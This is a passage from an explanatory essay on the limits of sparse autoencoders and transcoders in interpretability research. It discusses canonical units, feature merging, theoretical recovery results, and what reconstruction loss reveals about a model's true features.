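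Tacit knowledge need not increase the loss. A full set of transcoders might imitate every step of such a search and predict perfectly, yet a person reading the features would still find none that explains why A is better. The objection would therefore stand even if researchers closed the gap, because it concerns what people can learn from a catalogue of features, and the loss measures only how well the replacement predicts.

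A reader replied that current techniques cannot tell whether the strong version of the linear hypothesis is false or whether it is true but with features people can't interpret. Smith answered that a structure with a clear role in the algorithm that did not fit the feature model would be evidence against the hypothesis. Another reader asked whether MLPs were an obvious example, and Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the title would have been better with "is wrong". The review also described SAEs as more useful for exploration than for finding a model's true variables.

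### Are there canonical units?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit splits into smaller ones. To test atomicity, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It expressed each of 49,152 feature directions using about four of 2,304 more basic ones.

A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others, including words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of SAEs about the same size as the meta-SAE. But they explained only 55 percent of the variance in the original features' directions, leaving 45 percent unexplained. Even a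 perfect split would not show that the model uses the parts separately, because it might use the whole direction to retrieve facts about Einstein.

Training for sparsity encourages dictionaries to merge features. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes, and later layers read color and shape separately. A dictionary with one feature for each color and one for each shape has six features, two of which are active for each object, while a dictionary with nine combined features, such as "blue square", needs only one active. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly and leave the model's predictions unchanged, but training for sparsity favors the one with nine combined features.

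The preference would reverse if each activation contained three colors and three shapes at once, because covering every combination would take nine active features, while separate colors and shapes would take six. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that neither outcome depends on what the later layers use, so one layer's activations can't be used to tell which description matches the model. They think transcoders, which also use the next set of activations, are an improvement, but they agree with a reader that the standard versions have similar problems.

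Another reader thought this mattered less than the essay's title implied, because the contributions of "red square" and "red circle" to a later feature together cover those of "red". The combined dictionary therefore describes the same influence, divided differently. The reply was that raw neurons also contain the right information, divided the wrong way. The reader answered that neurons do not show which concepts are present, while interpretable features would, and that knowing this alone would be a great advance. One of the two critics conceded elsewhere in the discussion that their examples are not conclusive.

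Several researchers accept partial descriptions. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses to test on the original model. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts points to practical gains from interpretability that did not require a complete dictionary. Potts's examples include a 2013 attribution method that helped its inventors find a leading image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, which led to better state space models (an alternative to transformers).

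How much completeness matters depends on the claim. Smith distinguishes existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees. A researcher can show that a model has a feature for deception, and that the feature affects its answers, with only that feature and a good intervention. To declare a model safe because no such feature appears in the catalogue, a strategy called enumerative safety, the researcher must assume that nothing important is missing. A replacement model that predicts a different next token from the original half of the time is good evidence against that assumption.

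### When can an autoencoder find the true features?

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that every activation is a superposition of true features and show mathematically that the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error does not, in general, recover those features. It does recover them in the limit of extreme sparsity, and if the SAE also has exactly as many units as there are true features, the solution is unique apart from the order of the units.

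The result depends on extremely sparse features almost never occurring together, but in real dictionaries they do occur together. In the largest SAE of Leask and colleagues, the average feature is inactive on 99.96 percent of tokens, but because there are 98,304 features, 44 are still active at once.

In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third point in opposite directions, so they partly cancel and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The optimal SAE reconstructs this activation exactly, but it gives the features strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second shrinks to a fifth of its true strength and the third disappears. The network's later layers also receive only (0.5, 0.2) and cannot recover the 1.0 and 0.8 from it. The SAE has therefore lost nothing if "true features" means whatever the network can act on.

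A second example shows a real fault in the encoder. Three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE activates only the first, at 0.3, which leaves a quarter of the activation's squared length unreconstructed. The encoder fails to find a two-feature code, with strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, that would have reproduced the activation exactly.

A search might do better in a real model. According to compressed sensing, the theory behind the proof by O'Neill and colleagues, a search can recover *K* active features out of *N* if the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times $K \ln(N/K)$ and the directions are well spread. For 44 features out of 98,304, that expression is about 340, and GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so recovery may be possible, depending on the constant. But the theorem assumes that the dictionary is known and that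 activations are sums of a few directions, and Smith and others dispute the second assumption.

### What a failed dictionary can and cannot show

An infinitely large dictionary would reconstruct everything, so the failure of today's dictionaries does not show that no dictionary could succeed. The more serious claim is that no dictionary small and sparse enough to be useful can replace every layer.

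Much of the present damage comes from training, so it is poor evidence that features are an incomplete basis. Karvonen's short finetune lowered the loss without enlarging the dictionary. The residualized SAEs in Gemma-2-9B had the same features in both tests but did far more damage when errors could propagate than with clean inputs, so missing directions can't explain the difference.

The best evidence for a limit is error that remains even with both larger dictionaries and better inference, like the nonlinear remainder that Engels and colleagues found. A new SAE could still explain part of that remainder. The result suggests that ordinary SAEs are approaching an error floor at the layer the team studied most closely, but it doesn't show whether multi-dimensional features, or sparse features combined with a small dense component, could reduce the error further.

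A low loss also doesn't show that the features are the true basis. Colored shapes can be described by six separate features or nine combined ones, and neither set increases the loss, although the units are different. Readable features aren't enough evidence either, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual scores fail to separate a trained network from one that has learned nothing. There may be no true basis to find. Bushnaq and colleagues remark that one would first have to accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

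Average loss also gives most weight to common cases. Bushnaq suggests that destroying 95 percent of GPT-4's circuits might not change its output distribution much, because the remaining 5 percent could still get many of the most common predictions roughly right, whereas the same damage would show clearly in GPT-2. This is a conjecture, but it fits the finding by Kervadec and colleagues that a tiny share of edges is enough to recover the top token. A replacement for a strong model could therefore do well on ordinary text while lacking most of the mechanisms that set that model apart from a weaker one.
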